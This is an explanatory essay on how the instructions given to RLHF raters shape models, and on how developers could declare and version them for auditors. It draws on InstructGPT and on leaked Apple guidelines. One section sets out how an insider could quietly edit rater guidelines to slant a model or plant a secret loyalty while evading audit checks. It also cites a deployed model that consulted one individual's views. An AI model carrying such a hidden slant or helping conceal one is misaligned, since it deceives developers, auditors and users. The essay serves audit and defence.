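# Declaring the instructions given to human raters in frontier AI training

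## What labeling instructions do and why outsiders want them declared

Labeling instructions are the written rules that paid workers follow when judging an AI model's answers. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic build a large language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. In post-training, the developer shapes how the model behaves, including what it refuses and how much it hedges. A central method of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the best, and the developer then trains the model to produce more answers like the ones they picked.

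Each such choice is a comparison, and the person who makes it is a rater. Most raters are contractors recruited and managed by an outside firm, the vendor. Their main document is the guideline, but much other material also guides them, including worked examples, entry tests, and answers to questions in a chat room. Together these make up the instruction set. Outsiders rarely see any of it. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF, Lambert counts the collection of comparisons among the most opaque parts of the process.

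A developer could declare its labeling instructions to an outside auditor without publishing everything. It would tell the auditor which texts the raters worked from, when each text changed, and which comparisons the raters made under each version.

### One comparison, from guideline to model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The paper also includes examples of InstructGPT's mistakes. In one, a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. InstructGPT replied that there is no way to predict this accurately, then listed the many factors involved and several possible outcomes, including complete obliteration.

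Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their own instructions had partly caused this tendency. They had told raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning admitting what one does not know, so raters may have favoured answers that hedge.

Suppose a rater had to choose between two answers to the pumpkin question during training. One says the pumpkin will burst, and the other says it depends. The rater remembers the line about humility and picks the second. The developer stores the prompt, the two answers and the choice, but not the line that decided it.

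Next the developer trains a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score. The scores have to fit the recorded choices, and the usual link between the two is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

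The formula can quantify the effect of a change in wording. Suppose raters split evenly between blunt and hedged answers, so the gap is zero. Someone then adds a line about humility to the guidelines, and raters now choose the hedged answer three times in four. Odds of three to one correspond to a gap of about 1.1 points, and a reward model that fits the new data will score hedged answers higher by that amount on similar prompts. If the developer pools equal numbers of old and new comparisons, hedged answers win 62.5% of the time and the gap is about 0.5, a preference that neither version of the guidelines produced.

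In the last stage, the main model answers a further set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers in place of human raters, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on human rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the final stage used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, drop the separate reward model and train the main model directly on the human comparisons, but the raters' instructions still affect the model only through those comparisons.

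It is unclear how much the instructions matter in practice. The humility story is a suspicion, and Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how different instruction sets affect the data and the resulting model. But the mechanism is clear enough, and it has no step where anyone checks the raters' choices against the instructions.

### Whose preferences the data records

About 40 contractors, hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI, did the rating for InstructGPT. But Ouyang and colleagues wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The researchers wrote the instructions, answered raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and chose raters partly for agreement with their own labels. They also set the order of priorities, which differed between training and the final evaluation.

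The raters' own views still affected the labels. Raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and because of cost, most comparisons had a single rater. In one experiment, the researchers split the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the fifth group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters in the training groups. So most of what a reward model learns is common to the whole pool. Shared instructions are one possible explanation, but the raters had also passed the same screening and mostly shared a language, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these factors.

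Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers seldom state what their raters are for, and distinguishes three roles. Under *extension*, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide themselves. Under *evidence*, they inform the designers about a fact (is this dosage correct?) or a community's views (would most people find this offensive?). Under *authority*, they act as a representative sample of the public, and their verdict gives the developer a reason to comply even when it disagrees. Coyne reads InstructGPT as extension. A 2022 Anthropic project falls under evidence, because its designers mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" mean.

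Coyne does not discuss declarations to auditors, but a declaration would mean something different in each case. If raters extend the designers' judgment, the guideline is company policy that raters apply. The company may edit it as it likes, and the auditor needs to know whether the declared text is the one raters use and whether any changes were authorized.

If raters supply evidence, the guideline resembles the questionnaire in an opinion survey, and the auditor checks it for leading questions. Coyne notes that survey research shows very small differences in wording can shift answers substantially. An instruction that tells raters what to conclude spoils the evidence, even if the chief executive approved it.

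A declaration has to disclose the most when the developer gives raters the authority to make a decision. The guideline then sets the terms of that authority, and the auditor has to look for ways the developer took it back, such as tests that score raters against the company's own answers, or the removal of raters who dissent.

A developer can also misstate the role its raters play. Coyne calls this misattribution and considers it particularly problematic, because a company that steers its raters closely but presents them as independent judges appears to shed a responsibility for harm that it still has. An auditor who has the instructions can compare them with the public description. This works best if the developer names the role for each criterion separately, since Coyne recommends different roles for different criteria, such as extension for tone and authority for political controversy.

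### How honest raters can produce slanted data

These are all choices that a developer makes as an institution. A more serious worry is that one person could edit the instructions without the institution's approval.

A guideline section on questions about companies might include a reasonable-looking rule that answers should not repeat unproven allegations, illustrated with two examples that happen to involve the same firm. Raters applying the rule in good faith could start marking down answers that criticise that firm. The data would then be slanted even though every label was honest, and a model trained on it may well acquire the same slant.

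Banerjee and Aarne's *AI Integrity* (2026) supplies most of the background to this threat. They define an AI system's integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorized modifications. They note that post-training data comes mostly from private sources, so an attacker usually needs inside access to poison it, and that an insider can study the filters and shape the poisoned data to pass them. They think developers probably vet this data less strictly than text from the open internet. Their possible insiders include executives, who can often override security controls and claim a business need for unusual access, and junior researchers, who handle training data with little visibility. Banerjee and Aarne judge insider attacks moderately likely but don't measure the likelihood. For data from outside suppliers such as Scale AI, they want closer scrutiny and records of who has handled it.

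They most fear a secretly loyal AI. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defines this as an AI that advances its principal's interests while concealing this from other legitimate parties, including the developer. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which describes itself as a rough note, names an AI company employee as a possible attacker and seizing power as a possible goal.

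Banerjee and Aarne list attack routes ranging from poisoned data to swapped model weights, but they do not include rater guidelines. It is a small extrapolation from tampering with data to tampering with the instructions behind it.

Changing the instructions given to raters is harder for an auditor to detect than falsifying their labels. If somebody alters entries in the database after the raters have chosen, the record no longer matches what the raters did. An auditor can catch this by asking some of them, or by paying new raters to judge the same answers. Neither check reveals a change of instructions, because the original raters did make the recorded choices, and new raters given the same text will tend to make them too. Agreement between raters may even rise, because a sharper rule leaves less to personal judgment. Editing one paragraph of instructions also takes much less work than altering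 a great many database rows. And since guidelines change often and for good reasons, the edit is easy to pass off as routine.

The text of the instructions, with its date and the name of whoever approved it, can expose this. This is why developers should keep a version register, a dated list of every version of the instructions, and why any change that somebody keeps out of the register (a quiet edit) should be treated as a warning sign in itself.

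An attacker who uses labeling instructions to bias a model risks exposure, because raters read the instructions. A line that demanded praise for a named politician would go out to dozens or hundreds of strangers, any of whom could keep a copy. The method therefore suits mild, deniable slants much better than hidden triggers. Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic political bias the least concerning kind of subversion, because evaluators can expose it by asking the model many political questions. Narrow slants are harder to expose this way, because the evaluator would have to guess which firm or person to ask about.

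*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, mentions a real example of a narrow slant. A deployed frontier model systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive queries. The paper distinguishes overt loyalties, such as directives in a published specification of the model's behaviour, from secret ones. Public scrutiny and market pressure may deal with overt loyalties, but secret ones need technical defences. Declaring the guidelines given to raters lets at least the auditor check one place where a loyalty could be hidden, but it does not address loyalties planted by other routes.

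### Declarations, audits and attestations

An auditor here is an independent outsider who sees material the public cannot. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. The access it proposes includes training processes, governance records and staff interviews, where auditors would find labeling guidelines and their history.

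A declaration is the developer's statement of the instructions its raters followed. An attestation is an auditor's signed statement that the declared process matches the evidence the auditor examined. Similarly, a company's management prepares its accounts, and an outside auditor signs an opinion on them.

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. The auditor can rule out materially significant deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. An attestation about rater instructions today would therefore mean that the auditor found no mismatch in the documents and data on hand. The auditor could not rule out a second set of instructions that they were never shown. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days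 or weeks, so the auditor should name the versions and comparisons the attestation covers and make no claims about later ones.

Software engineers use "attestation" for something narrower. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a system that generates a bill of materials for a trained model. Its attestation is a signed file containing hashes from the training process. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any character of the file changes. A verifier recomputes the hashes and compares them with the signed ones. A developer could sign a hash of a labeling guideline in the same way, which would prove that nobody had altered the file since the signing, but not that any rater had read it.

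*OVIG* (2026) deals with outsourced post-training, in which a model's owner pays a provider it does not trust. The provider commits to the final parameters and to evidence for replaying the run, and then a random draw determines which parts of the run an audit committee will check. A developer should likewise hand over its declaration before the auditor selects comparisons to inspect. However, the training dataset is one of the replay's fixed inputs, so a provider that trained faithfully on slanted comparisons would pass.

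### How much post-training still rests on human comparisons

The value of declaring rater instructions depends on how many comparisons people still make, and AI graders now do part of that work. Coyne calls RLHF the dominant method of its kind and AI feedback a major new trend, and cites early studies in which models ranked answers about as well as people, or better, at lower cost.

Lambert, in a chapter current to 2026, writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. He reports that professional workforces generate the datasets for the most popular models, but that many newer teams skip human comparisons altogether. Much of the remaining human effort, he adds, now goes into writing prompts and into tasks at the edge of what models can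 do.

In his account of a small vendor contract, worth about $500,000, revision is a normal part of the project. The buyer and vendor settle the contract first and agree on the instructions afterwards. The data then arrives in weekly batches over about six weeks. In the early weeks the two sides are still narrowing down their goals and methods, and the buyer expects to throw out a larger share of the data.

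AI graders need written instructions too. In constitutional AI, a model judges answers against a list of principles that people choose, and whoever edits the list can skew the results without any human rater noticing. If models made nine out of ten comparisons in a training run, a developer that declared only its guideline for human raters would leave out the instructions behind most of the data. The declaration should therefore give separate counts of the comparisons made by people and by models for each training run it covers.

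## Listing everything that tells raters how to choose

A declaration of rater instructions begins by listing all the instructions raters receive, not just the guideline. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an early OpenAI project in which raters compared summaries of Reddit posts. The guideline listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance, but gave no firm rule for trading one off against another. Raters would learn how to make those tradeoffs "through practice and feedback on our website". An auditor who read only the guideline would miss whatever raters learned there.

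Instructions given outside the written rules can have a lot of room to influence raters. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) reports that raters disagreed on about 20–30% of a random sample of Apple's preference data, usually because the prompts were subjective, difficult or obscure. Written rules settle little on prompts like these, so an answer in a chat room or a reviewer's correction probably affects raters' choices more.

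Published research often omits this material. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021) surveyed machine-learning papers and asked separately about training (practice with feedback) and formal instructions (documents or videos). Of the 45 papers with original human labels, 21 reported instructions with definitions or examples, two gave raters nothing beyond the question, and about half gave too little detail to tell. A developer's inventory should also list training and instructions separately, because raters can learn rules in practice that no document contains.

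### The parts besides the guideline

Raters may never see the text the developer wrote. A vendor can shorten it, turn it into slides or translate it, and raters then follow the vendor's version wherever the two differ, because it is the only one they have read. If a translator renders "maybe harmful" with a word closer to "suspicious", raters will apply a different threshold. The file raters open is on the vendor's system, so the developer has to ask for it in every language.

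Raters also get instructions when someone answers their questions. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), another OpenAI paper, mentions that the team sent raters instructions over Slack, a workplace chat service. The 2020 project also had office hours and occasional video calls. A rater will usually follow yesterday's answer about the same kind of prompt over a general rule read a month ago. The 2020 researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. The gap suggests that discussion can change choices considerably, though the discussed cases may have been unusual. Chat leaves a searchable log unless someone deletes it, but there is no record of a video call unless someone records it or takes notes.

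Mercor's *Writing great instructions*, a vendor's advice to its customers, recommends a spreadsheet called a clarification tracker. Raters submit questions, and the vendor's and customer's leads settle them. If such changes were recorded only in a Slack channel, an auditor would struggle to catch up, as Mercor warns that newcomers do.

Worked examples and FAQs override the guideline because they are more precise. Raters in the 2020 project also scored each summary's accuracy from 1 to 7. A summary with no errors earned a 7, and any claim that did not appear in the post, however small, capped the score at 5. The researchers referred anyone confused by the 6 to the FAQ, so an auditor without it could not say what a 6 in the data meant. Examples and FAQs leave a good record because they are kept in files, but the declared copy has to include every linked page and image.

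The answer key to a qualification test influences how raters choose. When OpenAI trained raters in 2020, it sometimes told them immediately which summary the researchers had preferred and why. The researchers kept the raters who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. For InstructGPT, one soft cutoff was 75% agreement on comparisons. If the key always favours the hedged answer, raters who pass learn to favour it too, and the test removes those who resist, even if the guideline never mentions hedging. The record of a qualification test consists of the questions, the key, the pass mark and all the scores, including those of people who failed.

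The labeling software also imposes rules, which raters cannot break. Lambert (2023), in *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, gave raters a slider from 1 to 8 with no midpoint, so a rater who found two answers equally good had to record a slight preference. The InstructGPT team encouraged ties and then dropped them before training the reward model. In the self-critique project, raters had to write a criticism of any answer they scored below 7, the top score, so giving a 7 saved them some writing, whatever the guideline advised. The record of these rules is the software's code and settings, with dates. The self-critique project had three interfaces, and each went through several iterations.

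A time limit can keep raters from applying a criterion properly, even if the criterion's wording stays the same. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, citing Bloomberg, reported that people rating Google's chatbot Bard sometimes had as little as three minutes to respond. Google told them to use their current knowledge or a quick web search, and said they did not need to do a rigorous fact check. Some of the answers concerned drug dosages, according to OnLabor's *TechWork July 13 2023* (2023). An accuracy rating given under those conditions is closer to a rating of plausibility. Timestamps show how long raters took, but the limit may appear only in the task settings or the vendor's contract.

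Rules on skipping determine which comparisons exist. Lambert's raters could do some light research on an unfamiliar topic or skip it, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* shows a Skip button next to Submit in the InstructGPT interface. If raters may skip medical questions, people with some medical knowledge will make most of those comparisons, but if skipping is not allowed, many of the choices will be guesses. A skipped prompt produces no comparison, so the auditor can see the effect only if the software logs each skip.

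Reviewers correct raters' work, and raters learn what reviewers reward. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a second rater often gave the first detailed feedback, and the first could respond. Mercor advises customers to write a rubric for grading raters' work. If the rubric and the guideline conflict, a rater who wants to keep the job will follow the rubric. Reviewers' comments and rejections are the record of what they reward, but a database that keeps only the final label hides the correction, so it must also keep the rater's original choice.

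Pay terms affect how carefully raters work. OpenAI paid its 2020 raters by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they finished, though it also fired the lowest performers. A vendor that pays by the task rewards speed. A bonus for agreeing with the majority rewards raters for guessing what others will choose, which may not be the choice that best follows the guideline. The terms are in contracts and payment records, many of which only the vendor holds.

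### Apple's guideline 3.3

Search Engine Land's *Apple's Preference Ranking Guidelines* summarizes a leaked Apple document that combines several of these parts. The 170-page document is titled "Preference Ranking V3.3 Vendor" and marked confidential. The word "Vendor" suggests that Apple may keep another edition for its own staff.

The rater first judges whether the user's request is clear, appropriate or potentially harmful. The rater then scores each answer separately on six dimensions before comparing two answers.

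| Dimension | What the rater judges | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Whether the answer does what the user asked, openly or by implication | Fully, partially or not following |
| Language | Whether spelling, tone, units and references suit the user's country | Raters flag mismatches |
| Concision | Distractions, and whether the length is right | Good, acceptable, bad |
| Truthfulness | Accuracy about the world, and fidelity to any text the user supplied | Truthful, partially truthful, not truthful |
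| Harmfulness | Whether the answer falls under a listed kind of harm | Not, maybe or clearly harmful |
| Satisfaction | The answer as a whole, taking in the other five | Highly or slightly satisfying, slightly or highly unsatisfying |

Raters compare answers on a scale of "Much Better", "Better", "Slightly Better" and "Same". A truthful and safe answer should always outrank a misleading or harmful one, even if the other is more eloquent. But Search Engine Land also reports that an emotionally aware answer might outrank a perfectly accurate one if it serves the user better, and Apple advises raters to ask which answer they would rather receive themselves. A rater who has to reconcile these rules will probably ask someone how to do it, and the reply is then also an instruction.

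Apple's list of harms includes an entry for its own brand, which covers anything related to the company's marketing, news, people and products. The rule might only stop the assistant from speaking for the company, or it might teach the model to avoid criticism of Apple. The heading is consistent with either, so an auditor would need the rule's full text and examples to tell which. The "not harmful" rating also refers to a separate document, Apple's Safety Evaluation Guidelines, so a declaration that included all 170 pages would still omit a text that raters are supposed to apply.

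The rating tool also instructs raters by restricting which ratings they can submit. It shows an error and rejects the submission if a rater gives "Highly Satisfying" to an answer that is badly written, overly verbose, less than fully truthful or even slightly harmful, or that fails to follow instructions.

Suppose an answer explains a tax rule very well but gets a minor date wrong. The rater marks it "Partially Truthful", then "Highly Satisfying", and gets the error message. The rater can clear it by lowering the satisfaction score, as Apple presumably intended, or by raising the truthfulness score to "Truthful". The second choice adds a false label to the data that the rater would not otherwise have given. The final record then looks the same as that of a rater who never noticed the wrong date, and only a log of refused submissions would show the difference.

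Apple states in its guideline that software blocks certain combinations of ratings, but a developer could add such a block without mentioning it anywhere. The block would still show in the ratings, because people occasionally break written rules. If thousands of ratings contain no forbidden combinations, software is probably enforcing the rule.

### The InstructGPT documents and a vendor's template

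The public repository for OpenAI's *InstructGPT* (2022) links to two instruction documents. Under the first, raters judge whether answers are helpful, truthful and harmless. For most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness matter more than helpfulness. Raters can prefer a less truthful or harmless answer only if the difference is slight, the answer is much more helpful, and the task is not high-stakes, such as giving medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, they should ask which answer they would want from a customer assistant, and otherwise use their best judgment.

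OpenAI's exception and Apple's rule can lead raters to different choices. If one answer explains a chess opening well but contains a small factual error, and another is correct but barely helps, OpenAI's exception favours the first and Apple's "always", read strictly, favours the second. OpenAI also left the weighing to its raters, while Apple built some of it into the tool.

The second document covers toxicity. Raters see the start of a sentence, which may be offensive, and score how a model continued it. The introduction sets a scale of 0 to 2 for every score, but the definition of continuity (how plausibly the text carries on) uses a scale of 1 to 7. A later passage gives 2 as the score for a plausible continuation. Raters presumably went by the buttons the interface showed them, so an auditor would learn more from the interface than from the text.

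Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a template for customers, asks raters to rank answers by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order. A developer that copied it unedited would adopt Mercor's priorities, which are close to the reverse of Apple's. Mercor wants the instruction document to contain everything raters need, and lists its usual components as links, background, task guidelines, an FAQ, a style guide, a grading rubric and examples. The list omits pay, time limits, entry tests and software blocks, so a developer that followed it carefully would produce a good guideline but would still need to declare those items.

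### Whether the ratings train a model or only evaluate it

Both documents in OpenAI's repository applied to evaluation. While collecting the training data, the InstructGPT researchers had told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. Someone who mistook the public text for the training instructions would get the priorities backwards. Lambert notes that his comparison guideline derives partly from the public text.

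Apple tells raters that the purpose of their project is to evaluate the assistant's responses. Yet Apple's 2024 technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, describes very similar labels as training data. Raters chose between two answers, marked their preference at one of four levels, and graded each answer for instruction following, conciseness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Apple trained the reward model on both the preferences and the grades. The similarity does not prove that guideline 3.3 governed this kind of data, but if it did, a rater who raised a truthfulness score to get past the block changed a training label.

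Raters often can't tell how their ratings are used. Slashdot's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* quotes a Guardian interview in which a rater of Google's AI said she had no idea how hers were used. According to OnLabor, Google said in 2023 that a sliding scale gives more precise feedback to improve the models, which could describe either use. A third possible use is training a system to rate answers automatically. Internal documents suggest that the vendor GlobalLogic was using human ratings this way, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*.

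The developer therefore has to use its own training records to declare how it used each batch. It might have used a batch to train the reward model, the main model or an automatic grader, to help choose between candidate models, or only to measure a finished one. The declaration should include evaluation data because that data can determine which candidate the company releases. A developer can also add an old evaluation batch to a later training set, so it should declare whether it has done so or reserves the right to.

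### A narrow or a broad declaration

A declaration can be narrow, covering only the guideline, or broad, covering the whole instruction set. A narrow declaration is easier to prepare and check. The guideline is usually one file, which the developer can hash and the auditor can read in a few days. Raters can confirm that they recognise it, and the vendor has little to hand over. The auditor can also check the claim fully, because the developer doesn't claim that the guideline is everything raters were told.

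A narrow declaration, which covers only the written guideline, shows an insider where not to put a slant. Someone who wanted raters to go easy on a particular company could change three entries in the answer key, or answer a question in the chat room, and the declaration would still be accurate. A narrow declaration can also mislead without bad intent, for example if the guideline has a strict rule on truthfulness but raters have only three minutes per answer.

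A broad declaration closes many of these gaps but has considerable drawbacks. A six-week project with ten clarifications a week produces sixty changes to track. Chat logs contain raters' personal details and their complaints about pay. Raters who know that an outsider reads the channel may ask fewer questions, or move to a private group that leaves no record. An answer key is useless as a test once raters have seen it, so only the auditor can receive it. Nobody can show that a broad declaration is complete, because people also give instructions in conversation.

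A workable compromise is for the developer to list every part, with its owner and dates, but hand over the full contents only of those that exist as documents, settings or code. For chat, the developer adopts a rule that an answer binds raters only after it is entered in the clarification tracker, and the auditor reads a sample of the chat logs. The auditor can then cite any ruling that appears in the chat but not in the tracker as a breach. The rule won't stop an offhand remark from swaying raters, but it gives honest staff an easy way to comply and makes it harder to pass off an unannounced change as routine.

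### A checklist for the auditor

1. Collect the files that raters opened, from the vendor as well as the developer, and compare them with the developer's original. Have an independent translator put foreign-language versions back into the original language.
2. Follow every link and cross-reference in the guideline. List the documents behind them, and treat any that the developer withholds as undeclared.
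3. Search a sample of the chat logs for rulings that never reached the clarification tracker. Ask who held calls or office hours, and whether anyone kept notes.
4. Take the entry test using only the guideline. Wherever the key requires an answer that the guideline does not support, record the unwritten rule.
5. Label some comparisons in the same version of the interface that raters used. Try combinations of scores that the guideline permits, and note every block, required field and default setting.
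6. Obtain the time limits, skipping rules, pay terms and grounds for dismissal. Compare the time limit with how long the guideline's own checks take to carry out.
7. Read the reviewers' rubric next to the guideline, then examine a sample of corrected comparisons with the original choices still visible.
8. For each batch, get a written statement of what the ratings were for, and check it against the list of datasets in the training run.
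9. Find out who can change each part without a second person's approval. Software settings and answer keys deserve the same question as the guideline.
10. Interview raters whom the auditor has picked, without the vendor present. Ask what they consult when the guideline does not settle a comparison.
11. List in the attestation every part that the developer could not produce, such as calls without notes or deleted channels, and the batches it affected.

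## Recording each revision and the batch it governed

Collecting raters' comparisons takes weeks or months, and the people running the collection revise the instructions along the way. A developer's full list of instructions therefore covers only the versions in use on one day. An auditor who receives only the latest version may misjudge comparisons that raters made under an earlier one.

### Why instructions change during collection

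OpenAI's researchers wrote in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that their instructions "evolved over the course of the project" as they gave raters feedback, changed the extra questions raters answered about each output, and learned more about what they wanted to measure. They also rewrote confusing or inconsistent passages.

Some revisions cover prompts nobody foresaw. A rater asks whether a poem may contain a false date, and the researcher's answer goes into the next edition. Other revisions try to reduce disagreement. If raters split evenly on medical questions, the team may try a more precise rule before it pays for more data. Revisions can also follow a change in company policy, for example after a lawsuit or before an election.

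New models also give raters new things to judge. OpenAI's method allowed for repeated rounds, in which raters compare the current best model's answers and researchers then train a new reward model and a new main model. If raters reward thorough answers in one round, the next model may pad its answers, and the researchers would then need a rule against padding that would have been of little use in the earlier round.

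Sometimes researchers drop a question altogether. At first, raters for InstructGPT marked whether an output was "potentially harmful". The researchers stopped asking this because raters had to speculate too much about how somebody would eventually use the output. They asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected class.

All of this is ordinary. A register with two entries for a year-long project should worry an auditor more than one with sixty.

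### What the version register holds

Each entry in the version register should contain:

- The full text of the new version, as a stored copy. A link to a live document won't do, because it leads to whatever the document contains today.
- The difference from the last version, which software should compute. An author who summarizes the changes by hand can leave out a sentence.
- The reason for each change, with the evidence behind it, such as raters' questions or an agreement rate.
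- The author, by name. An auditor can't interview "the policy team".
- The approver, who should be a different person. If a change went out before anyone approved it, the entry gives both times.
- The time of effect at each vendor, meaning when raters there first worked from the new text.
- The comparisons governed, as a count and a list of record numbers.

Every edit gets an entry, even a corrected typo. Most edits will make no difference to the data, but the person making an edit should not decide whether it is too small to record. Changes to answer keys, time limits and software settings get entries too. If an entry turns out to be wrong, the developer adds a correction and leaves the original in place.

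The time a revision took effect is probably the hardest field to fill in. Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, cites a count by the Dutch research centre SOMO that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediary companies for data work. Some contracts pass through further subsidiaries in India or the Philippines. A revision issued on Monday might reach one vendor's raters that afternoon and another's five working days later, after translation. If the slower vendor's raters make 2,000 comparisons a day, a register with a single date would assign 10,000 comparisons to a text those raters had not yet seen.

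Several changes can also happen at once. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a freelance communications expert, whom it calls Victoria, who worked for a leading AI lab through a talent broker. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and workers got no pay for assignments that ran over. The project's workforce tripled at the same time. If raters' choices in such a project shifted that week, the cause could be the shorter limit, the pay rule or the new raters' inexperience, rather than any change to the guideline. Recording each change separately, with its time, gives an analyst some chance of telling these causes apart, though not if everything changed on the same day.

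The count of comparisons needs a stated unit, such as prompts or pairs. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and one ranking yields between six and 36 pairs. The 33,000 prompts used to train its reward model could therefore have produced about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, before the researchers removed ties. An entry that lists "1,000 items" under a version could mean 6,000 comparisons or 36,000. Once the unit is clear, the auditor can add up the counts for all versions and compare the total with the size of the dataset. Any difference means that some comparisons have no version, or more than one.

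### InstructGPT's two orders of priority

The InstructGPT researchers ranked helpfulness first in training, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations because those were what they really cared about. They explained that teaching the model the same order would have meant deciding when it should refuse a request, and they left those decisions to future work. They noted that different applications carry different risks, and that a model trained to refuse might also turn down innocent requests.

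A user might ask for a fake doctor's note to get a day off work. One answer supplies a convincing note, and the other declines and suggests how to ask for leave. A rater labeling training data would probably pick the note because it does what the user asked, but the same rater would probably pick the refusal in the final evaluation. Both choices are correct under the instructions in force at the time, so a researcher who later added the evaluation ratings to a training set would add contradictions on exactly the prompts where safety matters.

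The effect on InstructGPT's published results is hard to judge. Raters using the evaluation instructions preferred its answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time, although its reward model was trained on comparisons made under the opposite order of priorities. Perhaps the order seldom affects a comparison, because most prompts involve no conflict between helping and avoiding harm. Or GPT-3's answers may have been so much weaker that raters would have preferred InstructGPT's under either order.

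A register for this project would need to record each version's purpose, because the two orders of priority differ by purpose and not just by date. The appendix on the instructions explains why the priorities differed but gives no version numbers or dates. Dates would also matter for the dropped question, because a later user of the data has to know whether the rater considered an output with no "potentially harmful" mark harmless or never saw the question.

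### Apple and TransPerfect

A 2025 dispute over Apple's guidelines shows how little outsiders can establish from leaked copies. TransPerfect, a language-services firm, had about 200 people in Barcelona rating answers from Apple's models. Politico obtained two documents the raters had worked from. One was in use from 2024 until early 2025, and Apple issued the other in March 2025, two months after Donald Trump's second inauguration.

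According to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*, Politico found that the March document no longer had sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism". Apple had also added diversity policies, vaccines, elections and several territorial disputes to a list of sensitive topics. MobileSyrup (2025) quotes the 2024 text, which described intolerance as involving "a reluctance to embrace diversity and equality". The March document still classed discrimination as harmful.

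The Mac Observer's *Apple Accused of Changing AI Guidelines After Trump’s Election* reports that Trump's name appeared three times in the 2024 document and 11 times in the March one. The count alone is weak evidence of a change in policy, because the March document mostly gave more detail about similar examples. For instance, the 2024 document filed the prompt "Why are Trump supporters so radical?" under political discrimination, and the March document explained that calling a whole group radical could be stereotyping. 9to5Mac adds that Apple had not changed how the model should ultimately behave regarding Trump.

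The March document also reportedly gained a section called "Apple Brand Impacts", under which raters were to treat questions about the company, its executives and its reputation as sensitive. But the leaked guideline that Search Engine Land summarized, version 3.3, is dated January 27, 2025, and already included "Apple brand" in its list of harms. In March, Apple may have added only a separate section and the names of particular people. The Mac Observer lists Tim Cook, Craig Federighi, Eddy Cue and the late Steve Jobs.

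January 27 was a week after the inauguration, so that date alone can't rule out a political motive for the entry. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025) dates version 3.1 to September 23, 2024, before the election, and version 3.2 to November 11. It reports no huge changes between the three versions. This makes it more likely that the brand entry predates the election, but one reporter could easily miss a single line in a long document.

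The leaks may not concern the same document. Version 3.3 ran to 170 pages, while *Novi AI model 'navija' za Trumpa*, from the Croatian news site tportal, describes TransPerfect's document as 125 pages long. The press accounts also disagree about what changed. 9to5Mac reports that LGBTQ+ rights and gun control were already on the sensitive list, while tportal counts them among the additions. The tportal article also mentions a new chapter on long-term risks of AI, such as emotional dependence and job losses, which has no obvious link to Trump. An auditor with the stored texts could quickly settle most of these points.

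Both companies denied the report. Apple called claims that it had shifted its approach or policy "completely false", but said that it updates the topics regularly. Phil Shawe, TransPerfect's co-chief executive, said his firm had received more than 70 updates over the past year and that none had changed any policy. AppleInsider, which was sceptical of Politico's reading, noted that the companies denied a change of "policy" but did not deny that the guidelines had changed. Apple could have removed the passage on intolerance while believing that its policy had not changed. But raters work from the text, and may have chosen differently without that passage.

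Shawe's figure of seventy updates a year is about one every five days. At that rate, TransPerfect would have received about 24 in the four months between versions 3.1 and 3.3, when Apple issued only two new numbered versions. Some of the updates may have concerned other documents or projects, and Shawe's year may not match those months exactly. Still, most updates seem never to have got a version number, so a register that listed only numbered versions would miss them.

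A complete register would give the reason and approver for each change. An entry might record that Apple removed the passage on intolerance because raters found it vague, or because a senior executive asked for its removal. The stated reason could be false, but someone would have signed it at the time, and if it cited complaints from raters, the auditor could ask to see them.

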